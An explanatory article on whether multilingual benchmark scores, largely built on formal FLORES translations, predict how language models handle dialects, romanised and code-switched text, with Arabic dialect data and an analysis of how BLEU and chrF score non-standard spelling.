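# How well multilingual test scores carry over to dialects, code-switching and informal language

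## What multilingual test scores are taken to show

A multilingual benchmark is a fixed set of test items in several languages, with answers or human translations used to score a language model's output. Developers use these benchmarks to compare their models across languages, and companies that build on the models use the published scores to decide which languages they can serve. Much of the test material is edited, formal prose that translators produced from English text. People typing to a chatbot often write in a regional dialect, mix two languages in a sentence, or write informally with no fixed spelling. A practical question for anyone deploying a model outside English is how far a good score on edited prose carries over to this kind of writing.

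Anthropic's *Multilingual support*, a documentation page for developers who use its Claude models, is a typical score sheet. It gives results on Global-MMLU, a 42-language extension of MMLU (Massive Multitask Language Understanding), an English test of multiple-choice exam questions. Each figure is a percentage of the same model's English score. An earlier version of the page, which used MMLU questions professionally translated into 14 languages, listed Claude Sonnet 4.5 at 97.2% for Arabic, 91.1% for Swahili and 79.7% for Yoruba. These figures are also relative to English, so a model that got 90% of the English questions right and 97.2% of that score in Arabic would have got about 87.5% of the Arabic questions right.

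Suppose a delivery company in Cairo reads the Arabic figure and plans to use the model for its customer chat. Its customers write Egyptian Arabic, often in Latin letters, with English words mixed in. The company reasons that the model is almost as good in Arabic as in English and its customers write Arabic, so they will get service almost as good as English speakers would.

In this argument, "Arabic" means both translated exam questions in the formal written language and whatever people in Cairo type on their phones. The conclusion follows only if the model handles the customers' Arabic about as well as the test's. Skill at picking one of four answers to an exam question must also go along with the ability to work out what an annoyed customer wants and reply usefully. The scoring must detect the errors that customers would mind. And the score must come from ability, rather than from test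 questions that appeared in the model's training data. Anthropic's page advises developers to test the languages relevant to their own use, so it does not ask anyone to take all this on trust.

### The basic terms

A customer's message to the Cairo company, "I want to know where my order is now", is roughly *urid an a'rif ayna talabi al-an* in Modern Standard Arabic. An Egyptian would more naturally write *'ayez a'raf talabi feen dilwa'ti*. The words for "want", "where" and "now" are all different, and the Egyptian version puts "where" after "my order" instead of before it.

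The *urid* sentence is in the **standard variety**, the form of a language that dictionaries and schools codify and readers expect in formal writing. The *'ayez* sentence is in a **dialect**, a variety tied to a region or social group that differs from the standard in words, grammar or spelling. Calling Egyptian Arabic a dialect doesn't imply that it has less worth, and it has its own rules like any other variety.

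Someone typing the same sentence on a phone may write *3ayez a3raf talabi feen delwa2ty*. This is **romanised text**, meaning text in Latin letters for a language normally written in another script. The digits 3 and 2 stand for Arabic consonants that the Latin alphabet lacks. A customer who writes *3ayez a3mel cancel lel order* ("I want to cancel the order") is also **code-switching**, or using two or more languages within one conversation or sentence.

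**Register** is the style suited to a situation and purpose. A customer who types "feen el order??" into a chat window would write quite differently to a consumer-protection office. **Domain** is the setting or subject a text comes from, such as news, health or, in this example, parcel deliveries. Register and domain vary separately. For example, a hospital report and a worried text to one's sister can be about the same heart condition but differ in register.

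A **parallel corpus** holds the same sentences in two or more languages, aligned line by line. If line 212 of the English file is "The parcel arrived late", line 212 of the Arabic file is a translation of it. A **reference** is the human translation or answer against which a model's output is scored. For a model translating line 212 into Arabic, the reference is the human translator's Arabic sentence. For a multiple-choice question, the reference is the correct letter, so the score doesn't depend on how a metric treats a correct answer in non-standard wording.

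The **transfer gap** is the difference between a model's score on a benchmark and its performance on the language that a given group of users produces. If a model answers 88 of 100 questions correctly in Modern Standard Arabic, but only 74 when the same questions are phrased the way Cairo customers would phrase them, the gap is 14 points. The gap depends on the model, the test and the user group, so the same model could have a small gap for Egyptian lawyers and a large one for Moroccan teenagers who mix in French. It can also be zero or negative. Both scores must measure the same task on the same scale, so a customer-satisfaction rating can't be subtracted from an exam score. A service with a mixed public would also have to weight each group's result by its share of the traffic.

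### Diglossia, and where a dialect ends

Arabic is a hard case for the Cairo company's reasoning because of **diglossia**, a community's use of one variety for formal writing and another for daily speech. Newspapers, textbooks and contracts are in Modern Standard Arabic, which children learn mainly at school. At home they speak Egyptian, Moroccan, Iraqi or some other regional Arabic. Messaging apps have led people to write these spoken varieties on a large scale, without an agreed spelling.

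A test in Modern Standard Arabic resembles almost nobody's everyday speech, whereas a test in standard English at least resembles the way part of the population talks. A model may still do well on Egyptian Arabic, because the two varieties share much of their vocabulary and the web text used to train models includes plenty of dialect, but a standard-Arabic score is not evidence of whether it will.

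Egyptian counts as a dialect partly for political reasons. A Moroccan and an Iraqi speaking their home varieties can have serious trouble understanding each other, yet both are said to speak Arabic because they share a written standard and a religious and literary heritage. Maltese also grew out of a variety of Arabic, but it has a state, a Latin alphabet and a standard of its own, and is considered a language. Serbian and Croatian speakers understand one another easily, but their languages have officially been separate since the break-up of Yugoslavia.

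The number of languages a test reports depends on where its makers draw the line between a language and a dialect. *The BELEBELE Benchmark* (Bandarkar, Liang and colleagues, 2024) avoids the problem by counting 122 "language variants". These include Serbian, Croatian and Maltese, as well as Modern Standard Arabic and five regional varieties: Egyptian, Moroccan, Mesopotamian, North Levantine and Najdi. This is more dialect coverage than is usual in the field. When a dialect has no entry of its own, the score sheet lists only the standard language, and readers can't tell that the dialect is missing.

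### One source corpus behind many tests

Belebele is a reading-comprehension test in which each item has a short passage, a question about it, and four possible answers, so guessing yields 25%. The 488 passages come from FLORES-200, a parallel corpus that professional translators made from English sentences on Wikimedia sites. FLORES began in 2019 as a test for Nepali and Sinhala (*Languages Still Left Behind*, 2025), and its current version is called FLORES+.

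For Belebele, annotators wrote 900 questions in English, and translators then put the questions and answers into the other languages. The passages had already been translated for FLORES, and the questions had to match them. Bandarkar and colleagues therefore told the translators to keep the dialect or variant used in FLORES, and to follow the passage on names, dates and units even where they thought it was wrong. In one Hungarian passage, for example, "Jesus" appears where one might expect "Jézus", so the translators had to write "Jesus" in the questions too. The annotators also found mistakes in the FLORES translations, along with some oddities that were probably differences of style or dialect between translators. Correcting FLORES was outside the project, so the new questions had to fit the translations as they were.

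This rigidity was meant to make scores comparable across languages. If every language has the same passage and question, a lower score in Wolof than in French should reflect the model's weaker Wolof rather than a harder test. Bandarkar and colleagues acknowledge that they put comparability first and that, by design, their samples do not capture language-specific features such as formality.

Belebele's Egyptian Arabic text is translated from English news, travel guides and children's reference books. An Egyptian writing about those subjects would ordinarily use Modern Standard Arabic, so the text doesn't cover the situations in which people write the dialect. The romanised portion is similarly formal. Latin-script Hindi, Urdu, Bengali, Nepali and Sinhala are common online but absent from FLORES-200, so annotators converted the formal passages letter by letter with the help of a transliteration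 tool. The romanised Arabic is Modern Standard Arabic, whereas the Cairo customers romanise Egyptian. All but one of the models that Bandarkar and colleagues compared did worse in Latin letters than in the native script, even though the sentences were well edited.

*SIB-200* (Adelani, Liu and colleagues, 2023), a second test built on the same corpus, goes further in reusing it. The test requires a model to identify the topic of a sentence, such as sports, health or politics, in 205 languages and dialects. Four native English speakers labelled 2,009 English sentences from FLORES-200. Their agreement was moderate, with a Fleiss' kappa of 0.44 (1 is perfect agreement and 0 is what chance would give). The team settled disagreements by majority vote or adjudication, dropped the rarer and more confusing topics, such as "business", and kept 1,004 sentences under seven labels. It then copied each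 label to the matching sentence in the other 204 languages. This saves labour and is quite reasonable, since translating a sentence shouldn't change its topic. But the team could make the Yoruba test, for example, without a Yoruba speaker reading the sentences, and any errors in the FLORES translations carried over into the new test.

Newer test suites combine several tests built on the same sentences. *mSTEB* (2025) covers text and speech, and takes its translation, topic and reading tests from FLORES-200, SIB-200 and Belebele. Several of its speech tests use recordings aligned with the same material. A model that does well on all of these tests has largely done well on the same pool of about 2,000 public sentences several times. *The AI Language Proficiency Monitor* (2025), a leaderboard, uses FLORES+ and SIB-200 and fills in missing languages in its other tests by machine translation.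 Its makers chose the translation system by its results on FLORES+, so FLORES+ also influences the machine-translated items.

Some tests of AI agents also rely on parallel datasets, which contain the same items in several languages. *Actions Speak Louder than Words* (2026) compares the procedures that tool-using agents follow when they get the same task in different languages. Two parallel datasets, FLORES-200 and Belebele, supply about 39% of its runs for each model. The study treats any dataset without a key linking the same item across languages as unusable. That rule is right for its purpose, but it excludes ordinary chat logs, because a complaint typed in Cairo has no matching Finnish version.

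Shared material also makes agreement between benchmarks less impressive than it looks. Bandarkar and colleagues found a correlation of 0.85 between scores on Belebele and on XNLI, an older test of whether one sentence follows from another, across 15 languages and three models. Like Belebele, XNLI consists of professional translations from English, though it does not come from FLORES. The correlation is good evidence that both tests measure something stable about how models handle translated text, but it does not help the Cairo company. Models may also have been trained on the material that benchmarks share. BLOOMZ had been trained to translate with FLORES-200 data, so Bandarkar and colleagues left its Belebele scores out of their analysis as unfair.

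### An audit of 51 benchmarks

*The State and Fate of Multilingual, Contextual Evaluation in the NLP World* (Uppadhyay, Beniwal and colleagues, 2026), from Microsoft Research India, surveys 51 benchmarks containing 242 datasets in 219 languages, so it can help show whether FLORES and its descendants are typical. The researchers used a language model, Claude Opus 4.6, to extract the datasets and languages from each benchmark's paper and to classify each dataset by whether its content was translated, whether native speakers took part in the annotation, and whether it was grounded in local culture. The model had to give a confidence rating and a supporting passage for each classification. Human reviewers then checked the entries against the sources and made the final decisions. The researchers took each language's family, script and amount of available data from existing catalogues.

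Uppadhyay and colleagues do not record dialect or register. A regional variety can be counted if a dataset names it as a language, as Belebele does with Egyptian Arabic, but none of the recorded fields distinguishes chat messages from encyclopaedia entries. Their audit is the most careful recent inventory of multilingual tests, but it does not show what share of them contains everyday language. It was designed to measure other things, though the omission suggests that researchers in the field rarely ask how much everyday language the tests contain.

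The audit does establish how much of the material is translated. It counts dataset-language instances, each of which is one dataset in one language. Of these, 56% are translated from English, 36% are natively written and 8% are partly adapted. Counted by dataset, 53% are original and 35% are translated from English. The two counts differ because a translated dataset can cover dozens of languages, while an original one tends to cover few. For the languages with the least data, the native share of instances drops to about 20%.

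The 36% is the share of natively authored text, meaning text that did not start out in English. It isn't the share that reflects how people write, because a native speaker can write a formal exam question. Uppadhyay and colleagues similarly note that factual questions drawn from Wikipedia can be native and still culturally shallow. Native text would probably suit the Cairo company better than translated text, but the company would still have to check what kind of text it was.

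The audit found little sign that models have memorised Global-MMLU. The team wrote nine paraphrases of each item and checked whether seven openly available models did suspiciously better on the original wording. This check flagged 1.7% of model-language combinations for Global-MMLU, against 45.5% for MGSM, an older set of maths problems. None of the seven was a Claude model, and the method is weaker in languages where good paraphrases are hard to produce. Still, memorisation seems to be a smaller problem for the Arabic figure than the difference between the test's Arabic and the customers' Arabic.

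Low-resource languages are tested on fewer kinds of task. The audit sorts tests into 15 kinds. The ten best-resourced languages have tests in a median of 14, while the 160 low-resource languages typically have tests in one to three. For the least-resourced class, translation and sentiment or other classification make up more than half of all testing. Safety tests, which check for problems such as toxic or dangerous replies, make up 1% of the test instances in that class, compared with 7% and 9% in the two best-resourced classes.

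Developers' own reports do little to fill this gap. Uppadhyay and colleagues reviewed the documentation of 23 model releases from 2024 to 2026 and found that 35% reported no multilingual dataset. FLORES-200, one of the three most cited, appeared in only four of the 23. Four releases reported safety results in languages other than English. The rest tested safety only in English or did not report any safety testing.

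## How building a translated test corpus filters out everyday language

Many multilingual tests take their sentences from FLORES, so its makers' choices affect much of the field. Researchers at Facebook, now Meta, published FLORES-101 in 2021 with 101 languages, and Meta extended it to about 200 with FLORES-200 a year later. An open community project now maintains the corpus as FLORES+, and outside researchers correct old translations and add languages such as Tuvan, Erzya and Emakhuwa. The original builders wanted reliable translations that they could compare across languages. At nearly every step the more reliable option was also the more formal one, so they filtered out everyday language without intending to.

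### Choosing the languages and the sentences

The FLORES-200 team listed more than 250 candidate languages and asked linguists at translation companies whether each had a standardised written form. Without one, two translators may spell the same word differently, and a reviewer has no basis for calling either wrong. The team left out many languages that lack a written standard or are mainly spoken, though it conceded that a preference for standardised languages has "notable downsides". It still included Egyptian Arabic, which has no official spelling. For some languages the team also had to choose one variety. It chose the literary form of Sicilian, Bambara and Southern Pashto, for example.

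The sentences date from FLORES-101. Goyal, Gao and colleagues (2021), in *The FLORES-101 Evaluation Benchmark for Low-Resource and Multilingual Machine Translation*, took 3,001 sentences from English-language Wikimedia sites. A third came from Wikinews, a third from Wikijunior, which publishes non-fiction children's books, and a third from the travel guide Wikivoyage. Ten lab members picked articles at random, then chose consecutive sentences from each by hand, usually three to five, avoiding very short or malformed ones. The sentences average 21 words. Just over half are about travel, and most of the rest are about politics, science or crime.

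Most of the filtering happens when the source sentences are chosen, before translation begins. A message like "where's my order??" is too short and too badly punctuated to qualify, and the three sites don't publish that kind of writing. The Egyptian translators, however good they were, therefore had no such sentence to translate.

Goyal and colleagues started from English Wikimedia text because it is free to reuse and covers many topics, whereas the Wikipedias in several smaller languages have few articles with well-structured sentences. They also checked whether the choice of site mattered, using spBLEU, a 0-to-100 score for how closely a machine translation matches a human one. Averaged over all language pairs, their model scored 8.6 on Wikinews, 8.0 on Wikijunior and 7.6 on Wikivoyage. These scores are close, but all three sites publish edited, explanatory prose, so the comparison covers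 a narrow range of writing.

### Translators, and what they agree beforehand

FLORES-200 translators had to be native speakers, educated in the target language and highly fluent in English. They needed two to three years' experience if they had a degree in translation or linguistics, and three to five if they did not. They also sat a test every 18 months. Reviewers typically had a translation degree and at least five years' experience. For languages where such reviewers were hard to find, the team accepted people with a more general language degree, or with no degree but a long commercial career.

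These requirements give some assurance that the translators understood the English and could write their own language well, but they also select for people used to producing formal documents. Even so, the translators found the style difficult in many languages. The FLORES-200 team attributed some of the literal translations it found to "infrequent usage of the target language in a formal, informative content style". For such a language, FLORES measures how well a model handles a style that speakers seldom write in.

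FLORES-200 also added a stage before the main translation. Translators and reviewers together filled in a template setting out how they would handle script, standardisation, spelling, borrowed words, newly coined words and the style of informative text. Every translator then translated the same 200 sentences, the reviewers commented on things like borrowings and register, and the two groups worked through their disagreements before the translators started on the full set. This preparation seems to have helped, as 10 languages needed retranslation, compared with 45 for FLORES-101.

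Because of this consistency, spelling varies much less in the corpus than in ordinary writing. A Cairo customer may write the word for "now" as *dilwa'ti*, *delwa2ty* or another way, and a model that serves the public has to recognise all of these spellings. When translators agree on one spelling, the corpus tests the model only on that one. The agreement was never complete, and the FLORES-200 team still noticed growing numbers of spelling inconsistencies, which it counted as a quality problem.

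### Automatic checks and human review

Goyal and colleagues ran five automatic checks on the text each translation company delivered. They tested whether the text was in the right language, whether the translator had copied the English, whether the length was plausible, whether a language model rated the text as fluent, and whether it matched the output of an online translation engine. The last check found the most problems. Goyal and colleagues had forbidden translators to use such engines, but some evidently did, and any language in which more than 10% of the sentences looked copied from an engine went back for retranslation.

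Goyal and colleagues don't report how many sentences the language check and the fluency check rejected, so their effect on dialect or mixed text can only be inferred. A language identifier could easily mislabel an Egyptian sentence with English nouns in it. The FLORES-200 team noted that language identifiers for web pages have difficulty with short messages, mixed languages and closely related varieties. A language model trained mainly on edited text will tend to give colloquial spellings a low probability, and so rate them as less fluent. Still, these two checks probably had little everyday language to catch, because the English source contained no chat messages or code-switching and a translator would have had to introduce them.

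The human review is better documented. Reviewers from a second company checked a sample of the translations, normally 20%, for nine types of error and rated each error as minor, major or critical. A language was included only if its translations scored at least 90 out of 100. Several languages never reached that score, even after repeated retranslation, and Goyal and colleagues left them out.

Several of the error types can apply to everyday language. Word order that is non-standard in the target language counts as a grammar error. Non-standard punctuation and English words that the translator should have translated also count as errors. Under the last rule, a reviewer could mark both "cancel" and "order" as mistakes in *3ayez a3mel cancel lel order*, although the customer chose those words and other Egyptians would understand them.

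A register error is a translation whose style doesn't fit the source and context. Requiring translators to avoid these errors is sensible, since a news report about an earthquake shouldn't read like a text message, but the rule also carries the formality of the English into every other language. Egyptians ordinarily write news in Modern Standard Arabic, so someone translating the report into Egyptian Arabic has few models for writing formally in a colloquial variety.

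Goyal and colleagues did ask reviewers to pay particular attention to unnatural translations, including word-for-word renderings that are grammatical but that no native speaker would write. This must have removed some stiffness, but reviewers were still judging whether a sentence sounded natural for a guidebook or a news report.

### Arabic dialects adapted from the standard

FLORES-101 included only Modern Standard Arabic. FLORES-200 added eight regional varieties. For four of them, Mesopotamian, Ta'izzi-Adeni (Yemeni), Tunisian and Najdi (central Saudi), translators adapted the Modern Standard Arabic translation rather than translating directly from English, though they had the English alongside for context. They also compiled a list of standard terms with their dialect equivalents so that they would replace each term consistently.

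How much a reviewer checked depended on how different the translation companies thought a variety was from the standard. Where they saw some structural as well as vocabulary differences, the reviewer read the term list and 10% of the sentences. Where they saw only minimal differences, mainly in vocabulary, the reviewer read just the term list.

A term list covers words, but dialects also differ in sentence structure. Suppose someone used a term list to adapt the standard version of the Cairo customer's message, *urid an a'rif ayna talabi al-an*. They would replace the words for "want", "where" and "now" with Egyptian ones. Unless they also rearranged the sentence, the result would be Egyptian vocabulary in a standard sentence structure, with "where" still in front of "my order".

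The FLORES-200 team measured how much six of the dialect texts differ from the standard Arabic text, using the 1,012 sentences on which researchers usually report results. For each dialect sentence, it calculated the share of words missing from the matching standard sentence and the share missing from the entire standard text. It also computed spBLEU between the dialect and standard texts, where 100 would mean they are identical.

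| Variety | Translators worked from | Words absent from the matching standard sentence | Words absent from the whole standard text | Overlap with the standard text (spBLEU) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Najdi | Standard Arabic | 3.0% | 2.4% | 94.8 |
| Ta'izzi-Adeni | Standard Arabic | 16.0% | 3.9% | 73.2 |
| Mesopotamian | Standard Arabic | 22.8% | 6.1% | 61.8 |
| Tunisian | Standard Arabic | 32.3% | 8.5% | 50.5 |
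| Egyptian | English | 37.3% | 8.6% | 41.9 |
| South Levantine | English | 42.1% | 17.4% | 32.6 |

The Najdi text is essentially Modern Standard Arabic with about one word in thirty changed. The Egyptian and South Levantine figures are harder to interpret because two translators working separately on the same English sentence will choose different words even if they write the same variety. Part of the 37% for Egyptian is therefore ordinary disagreement between translators, a possibility the FLORES-200 team also raises. Comparing each text with the whole standard text should reduce this problem. On that measure, Egyptian is level with Tunisian, and more than nine in ten words of the Egyptian text also occur somewhere in the standard one.

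Some of the closeness may be genuine. The translators of the exam questions in *DialectalArabicMMLU* (2025) had instructions to sound authentic in their dialect, even if the result was close to the standard. Saudi Arabic was still the closest to the standard of the five dialects. This makes a Najdi text that looks fairly standard less surprising, but it hardly accounts for one with 97% of its words unchanged.

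Users of the corpus have complained about this too. *Correcting FLORES Evaluation Dataset for Four African Languages* (Abdulmumin, Mkhwanazi and colleagues, 2024) lists problems they reported on the project's public pages. One was that the Mesopotamian, Ta'izzi-Adeni, Najdi and Moroccan texts are too similar to standard Arabic. Moroccan was not among the four adapted varieties, so if the complaint is right, translating a formal English sentence can produce near-standard Arabic even when the translator doesn't start from the standard Arabic text. Another was that the Cantonese entry contained Mandarin in traditional characters.

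At least one related dataset has the wrong dialect label. FLEURS, a speech benchmark whose prompts come from FLORES, labels its Arabic portion with a code that means Egyptian Arabic. *Data Quality Issues in Multilingual Speech Datasets* (2025) reports that an automatic classifier labelled 98.6% of those prompts as Modern Standard Arabic and none as dialect. The paper suggests that the makers of FLEURS may have picked Egypt because they needed a country code for a language that belongs to no single country.

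Belebele and SIB-200 reuse the FLORES-200 texts, so a Najdi score on either is largely a second standard-Arabic score. Developers also still use the dialect texts directly. *Jais 2* (2026), the technical report on a family of Arabic-centred language models, reports results for translating Najdi and other dialects into Modern Standard Arabic. On the FLORES-200 text, a program that returned the Najdi input unchanged would score about 95 spBLEU on this task. *Jais 3* (2026), published in November, still uses FLORES+ to test translation in eight Arabic dialects, though it adds dialect tests from other sources.

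*Building Arabic NLP from the Ground Up* (2026), a retrospective on twenty years of work in the field, raises a more basic objection. It argues that researchers, including those who wrote it, spent too long treating dialects as standard Arabic with some adjustments. Models trained on standard news text fail on dialect constructions that don't exist in the standard, and the retrospective concludes that each dialect needs its own resources. The argument is mainly about building models, but it applies at least as strongly to tests. An adapted text contains few constructions that the standard lacks, because the translator would have had to add them. A test built from such text will therefore tend to miss errors specific to dialect.

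### What native speakers found when they checked

Two groups of researchers have since asked native speakers to review parts of the corpus. *Languages Still Left Behind* covers Asante Twi (spoken in Ghana), Japanese, Jinghpaw (northern Myanmar) and South Azerbaijani (Iran). One annotator per language compared the first 50 sentences of the development portion with the English source, using the error types and severity levels from FLORES-101.

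The researchers then converted these judgements into a score to compare with the threshold of 90. Goyal and colleagues had never published their scoring formula, so the researchers reconstructed it. A correct sentence earns three points, a sentence with a minor error two, one with a major error one, and one with a critical error none. The score is the total as a percentage of the maximum. For Jinghpaw, the published results imply 1 correct sentence, 21 with minor errors, 15 with major errors and 13 with critical errors, which gives 3 + 42 + 15 = 60 points out of 150, or 40%. The researchers' second formula, modified from a translation industry standard, subtracts penalties for errors in proportion to the number of words.

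| Language | Sentences judged correct, of 50 | Reconstructed score | Word-based score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Japanese | 34 | 76 | 83 |
| Asante Twi | 27 | 70 | 94 |
| South Azerbaijani | 12 | 64 | 86 |
| Jinghpaw | 1 | 40 | 71 |

The reconstructed scores of 40 to 76 are only loosely comparable with 90. A text with one minor slip in every sentence would get only 67 under the reconstructed formula, and the original formula may well have been more lenient. Twi passes under the word-based formula. The sample of fifty sentences is also small, and each language had only one annotator, so it is unknown how far a second speaker would have agreed.

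The choice of formula can't explain a result as bad as Jinghpaw's. The annotator found critical errors, which make a sentence unfit for use, in 13 of the 50 sentences. In one English sentence, police ask protesters to move back onto the pavement because they have to balance the right to protest against the traffic building up. In the Jinghpaw version, someone told people to move sideways and organise the houses that were blocking the way.

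Some of the annotators' other complaints are about the choice of source text rather than the quality of the translation. They involve difficulties that a Jinghpaw speaker wouldn't have when writing to a friend. Jinghpaw has no widely accepted term for a pit stop in motor racing or a net point in tennis, and no native word for spring, since the region doesn't have four seasons. The Twi and Jinghpaw annotators also often had to split long English sentences in two to keep the translation fluent.

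The register category seems to have caught very few errors. The Japanese annotator remarked that the translations were consistently in the polite register, which people use mainly when addressing someone, although news and reference texts are normally written in the neutral register. Yet the annotator marked no sentence as having the wrong register. Goyal and colleagues had also listed register among the categories with few errors. If a mismatch that runs through a whole text can go unmarked, a low count of register errors is weak evidence that the register is right.

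Native speakers can also apply their own standards. The South Azerbaijani annotator flagged spelling in 29 of the 50 sentences, and complained in particular about a missing invisible character that keeps certain letters from joining. The researchers acknowledge that usage varies in modern written South Azerbaijani, so part of the low score reflects one educated reader's view of how people should write.

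Correcting a corpus can have the same effect on a larger scale. Abdulmumin and colleagues recruited volunteers, mostly university students and researchers, to revise the public sentences in Hausa, Northern Sotho, Xitsonga and isiZulu. The volunteers changed 63% of the Hausa sentences in the development portion but only 7% in the portion researchers usually test on. The paper does not explain this difference. They changed about a fifth of each portion in isiZulu, and 6% to 8% of the sentences they reviewed in Northern Sotho and Xitsonga.

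Many of the Hausa sentences were so incoherent that Abdulmumin and colleagues suspected machine translation, which the check for copying was supposed to catch. The organisation Planned Parenthood, for instance, had become something like "planned parents". The evidence is circumstantial, because several of the wrong word choices matched Google Translate's current output but few sentences matched it exactly.

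Most of the corrections removed plain mistakes, but some replaced borrowed or informal words with standard ones. In Northern Sotho, *pabamente* ("pavement") was replaced with native terms such as *tsela ya maoto*. In Xitsonga, the revisers objected to *mwana wa* as slang and preferred the formal *muongori*. In isiZulu, "January" and *uJanuwari* both became *uMasingana*. Abdulmumin and colleagues suggest that the translator who wrote *pabamente* may have picked up the habit of borrowing an English word when the native one doesn't come to mind. Many bilingual people have that habit, so although the corrections make the text a better formal translation, they probably also move it a little further from the way people talk.

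### Translationese

Even a correct translation differs from text written from scratch. The traces that translation leaves, such as word order copied from the source, are called **translationese**. *Dialects of Translationese Shape Language Model Learning* (Kunz, 2026) summarises four decades of research on it. Translations, including those by professional human translators, tend to be simpler, more explicit and more conventional in style than original writing. Simple classifiers can tell translations from originals more reliably than professional translators can, and can also identify the source language.

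Translationese is separate from formality. A chat message translated from English can be informal and full of translationese, while a Yoruba newspaper article may be formal and have none. A corpus such as FLORES is more formal than everyday language and also contains more translationese.

The effect on scores is easiest to see when a model translates into English. To test Zulu-to-English translation, a researcher gives the model a Zulu sentence that was translated from English and compares the output with the English original. The Zulu may already follow the structure of the English sentence, and an English writer chose its content. A sentence that a Zulu speaker composed independently would probably be harder to translate.

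Goyal and colleagues knew about the problem but conjectured that its effects would be "rather marginal" for low-resource languages, because translation systems still made so many severe mistakes in them. This was plausible in 2021. Their own model averaged 1.6 spBLEU when translating between the languages with the least training data, and at that level slightly English-like word order in the input hardly matters. But they did not test the conjecture, and it becomes less plausible as models improve. Once a model makes few severe mistakes in a language, help from translated input could account for a noticeable part of its score.

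The later evidence points against the conjecture, though none of it tests the conjecture directly. Kunz cites a 2024 finding that translated test sets tend to be easier than native ones, which inflates scores on multilingual benchmarks. Kunz's own experiment is about training data and compares small language models trained on original English with models trained on English machine-translated from 24 other languages. It measures perplexity, or how poorly a model predicts a text, so lower is better.

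With a gigabyte of training text, the model trained on original English had a perplexity of 15.3 on ordinary web pages, and the best model trained on translations had 21.0. On the English Wikinews sentences from FLORES+, they had 11.8 and 13.3. The damage from translated training data was much easier to see on web text than on FLORES. Kunz warns that the web pages came from the same collection as the original-English training data, which would widen that gap anyway. The experiment also used machine translation into English, whereas FLORES consists of human translation out of English. The results are a reason to distrust good scores on Wikimedia prose, but they don't show how many points to subtract from a Yoruba score.

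### The case for translating the same sentences

There are still strong reasons to build a corpus this way. With about a hundred translation jobs, Goyal and colleagues made it possible to test 10,100 directions of translation, and FLORES-200 raised the number to more than 40,000. Most of these directions had no test before, including pairs of neighbouring languages such as Xhosa and Zulu or Vietnamese and Thai. Writing a separate test for each pair would have been impractical, because most pairs have too few qualified translators who can read both languages. Even with a single set of sentences, each language in FLORES-200 took 119 days on average, so it's not surprising that later benchmarks reused the corpus.

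The shared sentences also let researchers answer questions they otherwise couldn't. For example, Goyal and colleagues compared direct translation between ten South Asian languages with translation through English. Direct translation did better in 80% of the directions.

Comparisons between languages depend on the quality of the translations, though. If the Jinghpaw text is as poor as the re-evaluation suggests, a model that translates English into correct Jinghpaw will get a low score for failing to match it. A gap between French and Jinghpaw scores then reflects the quality of the test as well as the model. This is a worse problem for the FLORES design than formality, because it affects the comparisons between languages that the corpus was built for.

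The corpus builders were fairly open about the drawbacks. Goyal and colleagues judged that the benefits of testing so many translation directions far outweighed the risk of evaluating translationese. The FLORES-200 team acknowledged that its source text reflects what editors of English-language sites find relevant and probably misses much that matters in other cultures. It also commissioned separate translations in six languages, including chat messages and health texts, to test how its translation model would perform outside Wikimedia prose.

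Parallel text can be informal. MADAR, an Arabic corpus, has short phrases for travellers in the dialects of 25 cities, all aligned with one another and with English, French and Modern Standard Arabic. BOUQuET, a newer parallel set, covers several registers. FLORES could have kept its thousands of comparable translation directions and still included complaints, jokes and questions to a shop. It would have needed different English source sentences and more than one accepted spelling of a word, and its reviewers would have found it much harder to decide what counted as an error.

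## How scoring against a reference treats correct non-standard text

Most automatic scoring only compares the model's output with one human translation, so any difference can lower the score, whether or not it is a mistake. A human reviewer who isn't sure about a dialect sentence can instead ask whether another speaker would accept it. The scoring problem affects translation and other tasks where the model writes its own text, which is most of what the Cairo delivery company needs. It doesn't affect multiple-choice tests.

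A scoring method can mark down correct dialect for differing from the reference, or give a good score to output in the wrong variety, such as a standard Arabic reply to someone who asked for Egyptian. Sun, Sellam and colleagues (2023), in *Dialect-robust Evaluation of Generated Text*, call a method "dialect-robust" if it gives sentences with the same meaning the same score in any dialect. They call it "dialect-aware" if, given the name of a dialect, it scores the version in that dialect highest. These aims can conflict, because a perfectly robust method that doesn't account for the intended dialect will give the standard Arabic reply the same score as the Egyptian one.

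### BLEU and chrF

BLEU, the best-known formula for scoring translations, dates from 2002. It counts how many of the output's single words, and how many of its runs of two, three and four words, also occur in the reference. Researchers call these runs n-grams. The precision *p*ₙ is the number of matching n-grams of length *n* divided by the number of such n-grams in the output. A repeated word can match only as many times as it occurs in the reference. The formula is:

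BLEU = BP × (*p*₁ × *p*₂ × *p*₃ × *p*₄)^(1/4)

BP is the brevity penalty. It equals 1 if the output is at least as long as the reference, and otherwise e^(1 − *r*/*c*), where *r* is the length of the reference and *c* the length of the output. If the output is half as long as the reference, the penalty multiplies its score by about 0.37. Without the penalty, a system could score well by producing only the few words most likely to be correct. Researchers usually multiply the final score by 100. The spBLEU scores in the previous section come from the same formula, applied to pieces of words.

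chrF works with characters instead of words. It takes all runs of one to six characters, ignoring spaces. Precision *P* is the share of the output's runs that occur in the reference, and recall *R* is the share of the reference's runs that occur in the output, each averaged over the six lengths. The score combines them:

chrF = (1 + β²) × *P* × *R* / (β² × *P* + *R*)

chrF usually sets β = 2, which gives recall more weight than precision. A variant called chrF++ also counts single words and word pairs. Since an alternative spelling often changes only a letter or two, chrF probably penalizes it less than BLEU does.

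### A correct spelling against a wrong meaning

Swiss German has no official spelling. Aepli, Amrhein and colleagues (2023), in *A Benchmark for Evaluating Machine Translation Metrics on Dialects Without Standard Orthography*, print three versions of one sentence:

- A: *Sechs Mitarbeiter si wäge Verletzige behandlet worde.*
- B: *Sächs Mitarbeiter sy wäg Verletzige behandlet worde.*
- C: *Sechs Mitarbeiter si wäge Verletzige beschtraft worde.*

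A and B both mean that six members of staff have been treated for injuries. C means that they were punished because of injuries. Suppose A is the reference. BLEU software counts the full stop as a word, so each version has eight words.

| Compared with A | B: right meaning, three words spelled differently | C: wrong meaning, one word changed |
|---|---|---|
| Single words that match | 5 of 8 | 7 of 8 |
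| Runs of two | 3 of 7 | 5 of 7 |
| Runs of three | 2 of 6 | 3 of 6 |
| Runs of four | 1 of 5 | 2 of 5 |
| BLEU | 36.6 | 59.5 |
| chrF | 81 | 81 |

BLEU scores the wrong sentence 23 points higher than the correct one. chrF penalizes the non-standard spelling less, as expected, but it still does not distinguish between the two sentences.

A second reference can help, because BLEU counts an n-gram as a match if it occurs in any of the references. If the second translator wrote exactly B, B would score 100 and C would stay at 59.5. But if the second translator wrote *Sächs* and *wäg* like B, and *si* like A, B would score 59.5, the same as the sentence about punishment. Three words with two spellings each allow eight ways of writing this sentence, and few tests have even two references.

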